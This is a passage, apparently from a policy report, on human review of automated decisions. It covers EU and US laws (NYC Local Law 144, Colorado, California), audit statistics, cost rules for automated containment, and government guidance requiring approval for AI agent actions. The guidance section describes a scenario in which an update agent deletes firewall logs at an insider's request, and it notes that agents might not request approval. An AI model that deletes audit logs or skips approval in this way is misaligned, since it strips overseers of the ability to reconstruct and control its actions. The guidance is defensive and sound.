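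Under the 2018 guidelines and the SCHUFA judgment, the bank's claim should fail, because the employee adds nothing and the program's result decides the outcome. But someone first has to discover how the decision was made. The applicant sees only a letter with an employee's name on it, as van Terheyden did when Cigna refused to pay for his blood test. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person actually made a decision. The authority would need the bank's logs and a reason to ask for them.

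The AI Act contains a similar incentive. Some systems for uses listed in Annex III are exempt from the high-risk duties if they pose no significant risk, and the provider makes that assessment itself. One ground for exemption is that the system checks for patterns in decisions people have already made and is not meant to replace or influence those decisions "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act doesn't define proper review, and that a person may defer even to a system that is only meant to support her. However, the gap is narrower than their criticism implies, because a system for a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, as most tools that score borrowers or rank job applicants do.

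*Humanwashing* is a position paper with no new data, so it identifies an incentive without measuring how many companies act on it. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse than the better of the two when the AI outperformed the person, and better when it did not. A combination that does worse than the AI alone can still outperform the person alone, but the finding undermines the assumption that adding a reviewer always improves a decision. Wilson and colleagues advise readers who see the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it.

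Lawmakers can weaken the incentive by making duties depend on how much the system influenced the decision rather than on whether a person was present. The SCHUFA judgment does this for credit scores, and Article 86 of the AI Act does it for explanations. Article 86 covers most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. When a deployer bases a decision on such a system's output and the decision significantly affects someone, that person has the right to a clear explanation of the system's role. The article doesn't require the decision to be based "solely" on the output, so a bank that had an employee click "confirm" on every refusal would still owe an explanation to each refused applicant who asked for one.

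## American laws on notice, audit and appeal

An applicant who receives a rejection letter can't tell whether a recruiter read her application or just clicked "confirm". Some American laws therefore add safeguards beyond human review, requiring employers and other organisations to tell people that software played a part in a decision, to test the software's results, or to reopen a case when someone asks.

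### What each measure can catch

Suppose a hospital uses software to screen 1,000 applicants for nursing jobs, and the software wrongly rejects 50 of them because it misreads the dates on their licences. The hospital notifies all 1,000 that software is screening them. The notice alone doesn't correct the errors, but it gives applicants a reason to ask what data the software used.

An audit compares results across many applicants, so it could reveal that the software rejects far more Black applicants than white ones. But if the 50 mistakes were spread evenly across all groups, an audit for bias would find nothing wrong.

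An appeal can correct an individual mistake, because the applicant can send a copy of her licence. The share of mistakes that appeals correct is the share of wrongly rejected applicants who appeal, multiplied by the share of those appeals in which the reviewer finds the mistake. If 10% appeal and the reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes, appeals help 3 of the 50 wrongly rejected applicants. A perfect reviewer would help only 5. Getting more people to appeal would do more good than improving the reviews, and people are unlikely to appeal if they don't know that software was involved.

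### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) requires this notice at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one, and the law gives rejected applicants no appeal.

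It covers software based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, and that "substantially assists or replaces" a person's discretion. The city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a person's judgement.

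An employer can therefore avoid the law by having a person decide. The law covers a tool if a recruiter gives its score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and experience 25%. It doesn't cover the tool if she gives the score 35% and the interview 40%, although the score still affects who gets the job. Recruiters who weigh applications by feel may not know which factor counted most, and the employer itself judges whether the law covers its tool. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes this as "unfettered discretion". The law also sets no standard for the person whose involvement exempts the tool.

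### The impact ratio

The central number in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants advance, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

That result is exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule, under which American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The rule is a rough guide, and Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it or set any other pass mark. Under this law, an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might face a claim under discrimination law.

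If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference in who advances. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, the selection rates are 7% for men and 3% for women, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

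Missing data can change the ratio too, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Let n be the number of known applicants in a group, s the number of them selected, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The group's true selection rate then lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

where the lower figure assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them, and the higher figure that it selected them. If 50 more people had applied in the first example without stating their sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 (27%) to 90/150 (60%). With the men's rate held at 50%, the women's ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

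Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that those applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

### Few audits and weak enforcement

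*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 155 students searched for the documents that 391 employers should have published if they used covered tools. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). The 373 employers without an audit report may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

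A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues found more audits but left the same uncertainty. By early November 2024, they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all such software scores or ranks people, so the gap between these figures overstates how many audits are missing. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

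The published audits are also less informative than they seem. Employers may pool data from several companies that use the same tool, so an audit on one employer's website may include few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues think reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably include results from the same calculations. Auditors may also use test data when there is too little real data. At least one audit used scores for fake applicants from a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats real applicants.

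In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. That doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate, because an audit reports many ratios and some groups are small. If the highest selection rate of any group is 50%, a group of 20 people has a ratio of 0.7 when 7 of them are selected instead of 10. Wright and colleagues collected 13 distinct reports with 386 ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. Each report had about 30 ratios, so even if only 4% are low, a typical report will include one. Employers with worse results may have decided not to publish them.

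Two of the six researchers who wrote *Auditing the Audits* work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team has published its data and code so that others can check the findings. The researchers also point out that the law doesn't require audits to test for discrimination by age, disability or pregnancy.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with how it handled complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the department had found one, according to the compliance website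 RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

Complaints are a poor way to find breaches of this law anyway. An applicant is most likely to learn about a tool from the notice, so an employer that posts no notice also removes the main reason anyone would complain. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

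### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

Colorado passed a broader law in May 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, which was the first comprehensive state law on AI. It covered "high-risk" systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about education, jobs, loans, health care and similar matters. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, assess each system's impact every year, run a risk management programme, report discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general within 90 days, and tell people when AI was used in such decisions.

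Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement* says the law was meant to protect consumers from discrimination and signalled that states would not wait for Congress. A good argument for placing the duty on companies is that they hold the results for all their applicants, while a rejected applicant sees only her own, so a company can find a pattern of discrimination before anyone complains.

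Industry critics replied that the requirements were unworkable, would stifle innovation and would burden small companies most. Governor Jared Polis also thought the law went too far. President Trump's administration objected that rules on algorithmic discrimination force developers to take race and sex into account and make American AI less competitive. The objection about race and sex is stronger against a duty to prevent disparities than against an audit, because a company that must reduce a disparity may adjust its tool with those groups in mind. An auditor has to count people by race and sex but doesn't have to change anyone's result.

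The law never took effect. Colorado postponed its start from February to June 2026, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company X.AI sued to block the law, and the federal government asked to join the case, the first time it had done so in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act*. Colorado's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

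Colorado's replacement law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programme, the annual assessment and the 90-day report, and relies instead on notice and appeal. An organisation must post a clear notice before it uses a covered system. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review" of the decision. Discrimination law still applies, but the replacement does not require companies to compare their results across groups, so Colorado has given up the measure best suited to finding a biased tool.

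The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers any system whose output "materially influences" a decision, even if a person makes the final decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. A recruiter who gave a score 35% of the weight would still have to tell a rejected applicant about it. The law excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person, although a summary that leaves out a nurse's best reference could hurt her as much as a low score. It also excludes cybersecurity tools and, except for employment decisions, organisations covered by federal health privacy law, which include health insurers.

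The law defines meaningful human review. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the review, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and not "default to the system output". She must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations and the main factors behind it. The definition covers most of what separates real from nominal review, but it doesn't require that she have enough time or be protected from penalties for disagreeing. An inspector would also find it hard to verify that she didn't defer to the output, as with the independent judgement that Arizona requires of insurers' doctors.

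An organisation has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender might argue that 20 minutes of an employee's time costs more than the lender would earn on a small loan. In hiring, an appeal may also come too late, because the employer may have filled the job before the rejected applicant even receives her explanation. A bank, by contrast, can usually still make a loan a month later.

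Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). If a violation can be fixed, he must normally give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law will be in force for only half of that year, but New York's experience suggests that a small staff will find few of the companies that fail to post a notice.

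Part of the law was still unsettled in late October 2026. The attorney general had proposed rules to clarify what makes a review meaningful, including how to train reviewers, and the public could comment until 26 October. A federal court had also temporarily barred him from starting enforcement, with the agreement of the parties to the lawsuit, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). Companies must still comply from 1 January, but the state may not be able to act against violators until later.

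### California's rules on automated decisions

California's rules also apply from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The state's privacy agency wrote them under an existing privacy law, so they apply only to businesses covered by that law. It covers businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, handle the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such data.

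The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs or health care. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to decide "without human involvement". Under the rules, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

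If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the business owes applicants none of the notices or rights in these rules. This gives businesses an incentive to add a human reviewer, as Europe's test of "solely" automated decisions does, but California requires much more of that reviewer than New York City does. An employee who clicks "confirm" every five seconds hasn't analysed anything. A recruiter with 72 seconds for each application is harder to classify, because she might read the score and skim the CV, and the conditions set no minimum time. The business is the first to judge whether its reviewers meet the conditions, and an applicant who receives no notice has little reason to question that judgement.

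Before the agency settled on this test, Governor Gavin Newsom and industry groups urged it not to regulate too heavily, and it removed every reference to "artificial intelligence" from the rules, according to StateScoop. A May 2025 revision narrowed the definition of covered technology after broad criticism of the previous draft.

People have more rights than in Colorado when a system falls within the rules. Before using the system, the business must tell them how its output affects the decision, what role a person plays and what happens if they opt out. Afterwards, they can ask how the system processed their data and what result it produced. The business must also let them either opt out in advance or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. An opt-out protects even applicants who would never have discovered a mistake in the decision.

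An exception covers tools used solely to assess whether someone can do a job or a course, provided the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer could hardly be confident that a tool doesn't unlawfully discriminate without comparing its results across groups. The exception may therefore lead some employers to carry out an audit much like New York's, though it wouldn't require them to publish the results.

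### Firing decisions in California

On 30 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". From 1 July 2027 an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that the employer can't use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

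National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a warehouse worker whom timecard-analysing software reports as chronically absent. A reviewer opens his file and finds that he was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the software's finding to fire him.

The reviewer in this example catches the mistake because she opens the file, but the law may not always require that. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* reports that the reviewer must bring their own evidence, but the law's wording is weaker. It lets her corroborate the decision with the data that produced the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", such as personnel records or witness interviews. If she only checks the software's count against the same timecards, she will confirm that the worker was absent but won't learn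 why, so she can't tell whether the decision was right.

The law also doesn't define "primarily relies". An employer could argue that it needs neither corroboration nor written notice because a supervisor's opinion counted slightly more than the software. The notice must tell the employee that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact. The employee can also ask for a description of the data the system used about him, which helps him challenge a mistake. But he receives the notice only when he learns that he has lost his job, and it doesn't give him a right to have the decision reconsidered.

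Lorena Gonzalez, president of California's federation of labour unions, praised the law and others signed with it for putting "guardrails on AI at work". According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the law is much narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, included independent contractors, and usually required employers to give notice before using a system.

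### What the laws ask of a reviewer

The laws differ most in whether a person's involvement ends an organisation's duties, and in what they expect of that person.

| Law | When a person's involvement avoids the main duties | What the reviewer must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | When another factor counts at least as much as the tool's output, and the output doesn't overrule other conclusions | Nothing specified | July 2023 |
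| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Never, if the output still materially influenced the decision | On request, consider primary evidence and not default to the output | January 2027 |
| California, privacy rules | When the reviewer meets all three conditions | Understand the output and analyse it with other relevant information | January 2027 |
| California, SB 947 | When the employer doesn't rely "primarily" on the output | Corroborate the output with the underlying data or other evidence | July 2027 |

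Colorado's approach gives companies the least reason to add a nominal reviewer, because adding one doesn't remove the duty to explain the decision. California's privacy rules can put a competent reviewer in place before the decision, which also protects people who would never appeal. SB 947 does this too, but its reviewer may be able to rely on the same data as the software. None of the four laws' standards for reviewers sets a maximum caseload or requires an organisation to measure how many wrong outputs its reviewers catch.

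Nobody yet knows how well most of these provisions work. The two Californian measures and Colorado's replacement law do not apply yet. Local Law 144 has applied for more than three years, but the studies of it measured only whether employers published documents and what those documents contained, not whether employers changed or abandoned biased tools or whether applicants from disadvantaged groups got more jobs. A before-and-after comparison would be difficult because hardly any employers published selection rates before the law took effect.

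From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions the office has filed and how many companies it has given time to fix a violation. The law doesn't require the report to include how many people asked for human review or how often reviewers changed the decision.

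## When a decision should wait for a person

Colorado's new law lets people ask for a human review after a decision, while California's law on dismissals can require one beforehand. Reviewing beforehand prevents more harm from wrong decisions, but it also delays correct ones, and an intruder can do a lot of damage during the delay.

Whether to wait depends on how severe and reversible the effect would be, what would be lost by delaying, whether a person can check the output, and whether the reviewer has relevant information that the system lacks. The affected person may also have a right to a human judgement, which would be a reason to wait even if the software decided more accurately than any reviewer.

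### Severity, reversibility and delay

An action is reversible only if somebody can undo its consequences as well as the action itself. A bank can reopen a refused mortgage application in a minute, but by then the applicant may have lost the house. The table compares four decisions.

| Decision | Can someone undo the effect? | What does waiting cost? | What might a reviewer find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
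| Lock one employee's account | Mostly, within minutes | An intruder may reach other machines | Whether the employee is travelling |
| Delete a customer database | Only with a recent backup | A few minutes of a developer's time | Whether anyone still uses the data |
| End cover for a nursing-facility stay | Partly, but the patient may already have gone home | The insurer pays for more days | How well the patient can walk |
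| Reject a job applicant | Not once the employer has filled the job | Usually little | Why she has a gap in her CV |

The lock should usually go ahead at once, and the other three should wait for a person. In the nursing-facility case, the insurer pays for the delay, but the patient bears most of the harm from a mistake, so an insurer that considers only its own costs will automate too much.

### A cost rule for containment

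The error-rate formula for human review counts every mistake equally. In containment, the harm from a wrong block can range from a lost morning to a hospital shutdown, so a useful rule has to weight each mistake by the harm it does.

Suppose security software raises an alert and can either immediately block the suspect account or machine or wait for an analyst. Let p be the probability that the alert is true and C the loss from a wrong block. Blocking immediately is a mistake only when the alert is false, so the expected loss is (1 − p)C.

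If the software waits, a real attack causes a loss L in the meantime. The analyst may also wrongly clear the attack, with probability w, and the company then suffers a further loss H as it continues. If the alert is false, she catches the mistake with probability c, so a wrong block still goes ahead with probability 1 − c. Let r be the cost of her review. The expected cost of waiting is then

p(L + wH) + (1 − p)(1 − c)C + r

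Acting at once is cheaper when (1 − p)C is smaller than this sum. Subtracting (1 − p)(1 − c)C from both sides gives the rule:

Act at once if (1 − p)cC < p(L + wH) + r

The left side is the loss the company avoids when the analyst prevents wrong blocks. The right side is what it loses by involving her: damage during the wait, damage from attacks she wrongly clears, and her time.

With the invented values p = 0.9, c = 0.8, L = $5,000, w = 0.05, H = $200,000 and r = $50, the right side is 0.9 × ($5,000 + $10,000) + $50 = $13,550.

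| | Lock one account | Shut down a hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong block (C) | $20,000 | $2,000,000 |
| What review saves, (1 − p)cC | $1,600 | $160,000 |
| What review costs, p(L + wH) + r | $13,550 | $13,550 |
| Cheaper choice | Act at once | Wait |
| Act at once if p is above | About 51% | About 99% |

With the other numbers fixed, the choice changes when a wrong block costs about $169,000. The choice also depends on how much damage an attack would do. An intruder in a hospital's systems could easily cost more than $200,000. If H were $5 million, the right side would rise to about $230,000, and the hospital should act at once. Most of that increase comes from the 5% chance that the analyst clears a real attack. If a second analyst reduced that chance to 1%, the right side would be about $50,000, and waiting would again be cheaper.

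The hospital comparison assumes a rather accurate analyst. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict corrected 46% of its false alarms and wrongly cleared 12% of the malicious emails it had flagged. With those rates, acting without waiting for the analyst costs $92,000 and waiting costs about $26,000, so waiting is still cheaper. This analyst would be wrong about 16% of the time, compared with 10% for the software alone, but her review is still worthwhile because the mistakes she prevents cost much more than the ones she adds.

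The same reasoning applies to coding agents. Suppose one in 1,000 requests to delete a live database is a mistake that would cost $500,000, and developers catch only 13.6% of such mistakes, the rate among Anthropic's testers. Asking for approval then saves an average of $68 per request, well worth a minute of a developer's time. At the same rates, asking for approval of a command that could do at most $100 of damage saves about a cent.

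The rule leaves out several things that could change the answer. It assumes that a block always stops the attack, and it offers only two choices, although the software could often take a smaller step first. It also treats C and L as fixed. But reviewing a lock quickly reduces C, because ten minutes without access does less harm than a day without it. A shorter queue reduces L, though some intruders move too fast for even a short queue to help.

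The rule also treats each alert separately. The forty employees on a new mobile network would all trigger false alarms for the same reason, and locking out a whole department costs more than forty times as much as locking out one person. If an attacker stages a false alarm, the software's estimate of p will be high but wrong. The rule also compares average costs in dollars, but a hospital might reasonably refuse any one-in-ten chance of needlessly cutting doctors off from patients' drug charts, whatever the average cost.

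### Official advice on AI agents

Two sets of government guidance from 2026 list the actions that AI agents should need approval to take. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint advice from cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced it on 1 May.

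The agencies advise organisations to prevent agents from taking any high-impact action without a person's prior approval. They recommend approval wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, such as when an agent resets a system, sends data out of the network or deletes critical records. Organisations should classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, since an agent making that decision might not request it.

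The agencies advise that a system hold requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed them. Without logs, nobody can reconstruct what an agent did. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has permission to change almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs.

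The agencies accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but for high-stakes actions they also want a person's approval. This would spare people many routine prompts, but agents built on the same model may miss the same problems. The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so the approval rules are partly a safeguard in case an agent takes on riskier work. In August, after an incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice.

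Singapore had launched its own framework on 22 January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the digital ministry. The January text from IMDA, the government agency that wrote the framework, suggests requiring approval for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in health care or law
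- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything the user chooses, such as purchases above a set amount.

The list of unusual behaviour is a valuable addition because it can catch an action that nobody thought to classify as dangerous. The irreversible category is too broad to apply literally. An agent that answers customer emails might send hundreds of messages a day, and a person approving each one would soon stop reading them. A limit by amount or by recipient would work better.

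The June update to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) keeps the four categories and adds checks on the reviewers. Organisations should track how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond, since a low override rate or very fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping. Because a low override rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, an organisation would still need to plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them.

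IMDA also advises organisations to deny an action by default when the approval process fails, for instance because no supervisor is reachable. This default suits deletions and payments, which can usually wait. It is wrong for containing an attack, which would continue whenever the analyst was away.

The framework includes a worked example from Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company that uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by the severity of a mistake, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample of these every two weeks. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between programs, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The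 agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software to live systems.

The cost rule leaves out the option of keeping the agent out of the riskiest work altogether, which avoids asking an engineer to judge a proposal that may already have influenced her. Dayos's classification of password resets as fully reversible is more doubtful. If an impostor requests a reset, changing the password back does not recover the files he has copied, and an audit two weeks later would only reveal the theft. Whether the reset is safe to automate depends on how well the agent verifies who is asking.

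### Whether the reviewer improves the decision

If the goal is accuracy, a decision should wait for a person only if their involvement improves the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure this across many experiments. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured how well people and AI did separately and together. Most used older kinds of AI, so the paper is now partly out of date.

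Vaccaro and colleagues calculated 370 effect sizes as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). However, they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), as Wilson and colleagues also note.

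Combining people with AI improved performance when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46) and reduced it by about as much when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One research team in the analysis found both patterns using the same experimental design and equally accurate AI.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

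Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI, though the experiments did not test this directly. The hypothesis fits the hotel review example, where people could hardly tell real reviews from fake ones and so had little basis for overruling the AI.

The type of task mattered too. Combining people and AI reduced performance when people chose between set options (g = −0.27), as a reviewer does when approving or rejecting an output. It seemed to improve performance when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but that gain could be due to chance. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference.

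Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI again did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the comparisons also included the AI alone. In these, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18), so better AI has not removed the problem.

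Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, unlike in 2024. These patterns are exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

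Neither analysis settles how well human review works in practice. Results varied greatly between experiments, and the comparison is with whichever of the two performed better, which an organisation may not know in advance. Average scores also don't show how severe the errors are, so a reviewer who lowers the average can still be worth waiting for, like the analyst in the hospital example.

The findings suggest that if tests show the AI is better than the reviewer on the same evidence, giving her the final say on every case will probably make the results worse. She can help more by doing something the AI can't, such as phoning the accountant. The Swedish mammography trial used a similar division of work, letting the AI decide how many radiologists read each examination.

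### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that for many tasks, human review of general-purpose AI makes no sense even in principle. Both are University of Leeds researchers who write mainly about policing, and their paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

Narrow AI does a single task, such as estimating the chance that someone will reoffend. It produces a score with a known error rate, and a police officer doesn't need to check the calculation, only to decide whether the score makes sense given what the system doesn't know. A general-purpose model, by contrast, writes the analysis that the officer would have written. To find an error in it, she must already know the right analysis or work it out herself, and working it out takes the time that the model was supposed to save. Police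 forces therefore can't have both the time savings and the safety that they expect from review.

A reviewer cannot rely on the model's own explanation, because it may be plausible but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Relins and Birks recommend pausing the operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers have worked out how to evaluate it for specific police tasks.

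The argument fails for tasks that are easier to check than to do. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 is right. Suppose a detective needs to find a particular car in 400 hours of camera footage, and a model returns 30 clips. If each takes two minutes to check, she can finish in an hour. A curl maintainer who receives a working demonstration of a flaw can run it without repeating the search that found it.

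Let T be the time needed to do a task, k the time needed to check the model's version, and e the share of versions so poor that the person has to start again. Using the model saves time if k + eT < T. Suppose an officer needs three hours to summarise an interview, and a model produces a summary with 20 claims, each linked to a page of the transcript. If she takes two minutes to check each claim and has to redo one summary in ten, she spends an average of 58 minutes per summary instead of 180.

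But she has checked only what the summary includes. If the model left out an alibi on page 47, none of the 20 links will take her there. Likewise, the detective can quickly reject a clip of the wrong car, but she would have to watch the remaining footage to be sure that the model had missed nothing. Relins and Birks's argument is therefore strong for omissions and weak for claims that a person can verify one at a time. They also cite a 2025 study in which AI-written code often passed its automated tests but was still unfit for use, so a quick check can miss much of what matters.

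Relins and Birks also draw too sharp a line between narrow and general-purpose AI. The university's security analysts often used local knowledge to correct an agent based on a language model, though Relins and Birks expect people to contribute in this way only with narrow AI. The analyst who insisted on repeating every search by hand is a better example of what they fear.

Their objection to the label "high stakes" is harder to answer. A summary of an incident report seems routine until a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child needs protection. The officer who approved the summary could not have known how much would depend on it. One remedy is to require the careful check when someone makes the serious decision, so that the supervisor has to open the original report. Nobody would have to classify every document in advance, and the check would happen where an omission could do the most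 harm.

A general pause would also stop uses that officers can check easily, such as the search for the car. A narrower rule would let officers use a model to find evidence, but not to conclude that there is none.

### The right to a human judgement

Suppose, with invented numbers, that software makes the right decision in 98% of dismissal cases and managers do so in 95%. If only accuracy mattered, the employer should let the software decide. But even if the software is right, a dismissed worker might object that nobody listened to her, that nobody will answer to her for the decision, and that a person might have shown leniency for a reason no rule anticipated.

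The case against such a right is that it can harm other people. In 1,000 cases, managers would make 30 more mistakes than the software, and some of the workers they wrongly dismissed would have kept their jobs under the software. Letting each worker choose whether a manager or the software decides avoids imposing that risk on anyone who doesn't want it. But one worker's choice can affect others, for instance when a manager wrongly keeps someone who has been bullying a colleague.

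Laws differ on whether accuracy can exempt a system from human review. Article 22 of the GDPR has no exception for accurate systems, so a lender can't avoid it by proving that its program makes fewer mistakes than its staff. California's privacy rules make an exception for some tools that work and don't unlawfully discriminate, so review there is mainly a protection against bad tools.

Nominal review can't satisfy a right to a human judgement. Even if all of Cigna's batch denials had been correct, the doctors who signed them would not have judged anyone's case. A reviewer who doesn't improve accuracy may still satisfy a worker's right to a human judgement, provided they hear her, consider her case and can change the outcome.

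The right to human review doesn't always require the decision to wait. If software locks an accountant's account at two in the morning, she can reasonably expect a person to hear her side soon afterwards, but she can't expect the software to leave a possible thief connected until then. A dismissal should wait, because the worker may lose her income before anyone reconsiders it, and the employer can usually suspend her on full pay while a manager listens to her.

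## Human review compared with new regulation

An employer can promise that a manager will hear a worker before dismissing her, but someone has to make sure the manager does. The employer can do this voluntarily, a legislature can require it, or a court can make the employer pay damages for failing to do it. Scholars, regulators and companies disagree about which works best, and some doubt that a human reviewer should be the main safeguard.

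In the earlier example, a hospital's software misreads the dates on 50 nurses' licences. Suppose now that the city runs the hospital, and that the AI tool ranks the 1,000 applicants and leaves a recruiter to decide whom to interview. The tool puts the 50 qualified nurses near the bottom and a nurse with a lapsed licence near the top.

### Competent people under existing law

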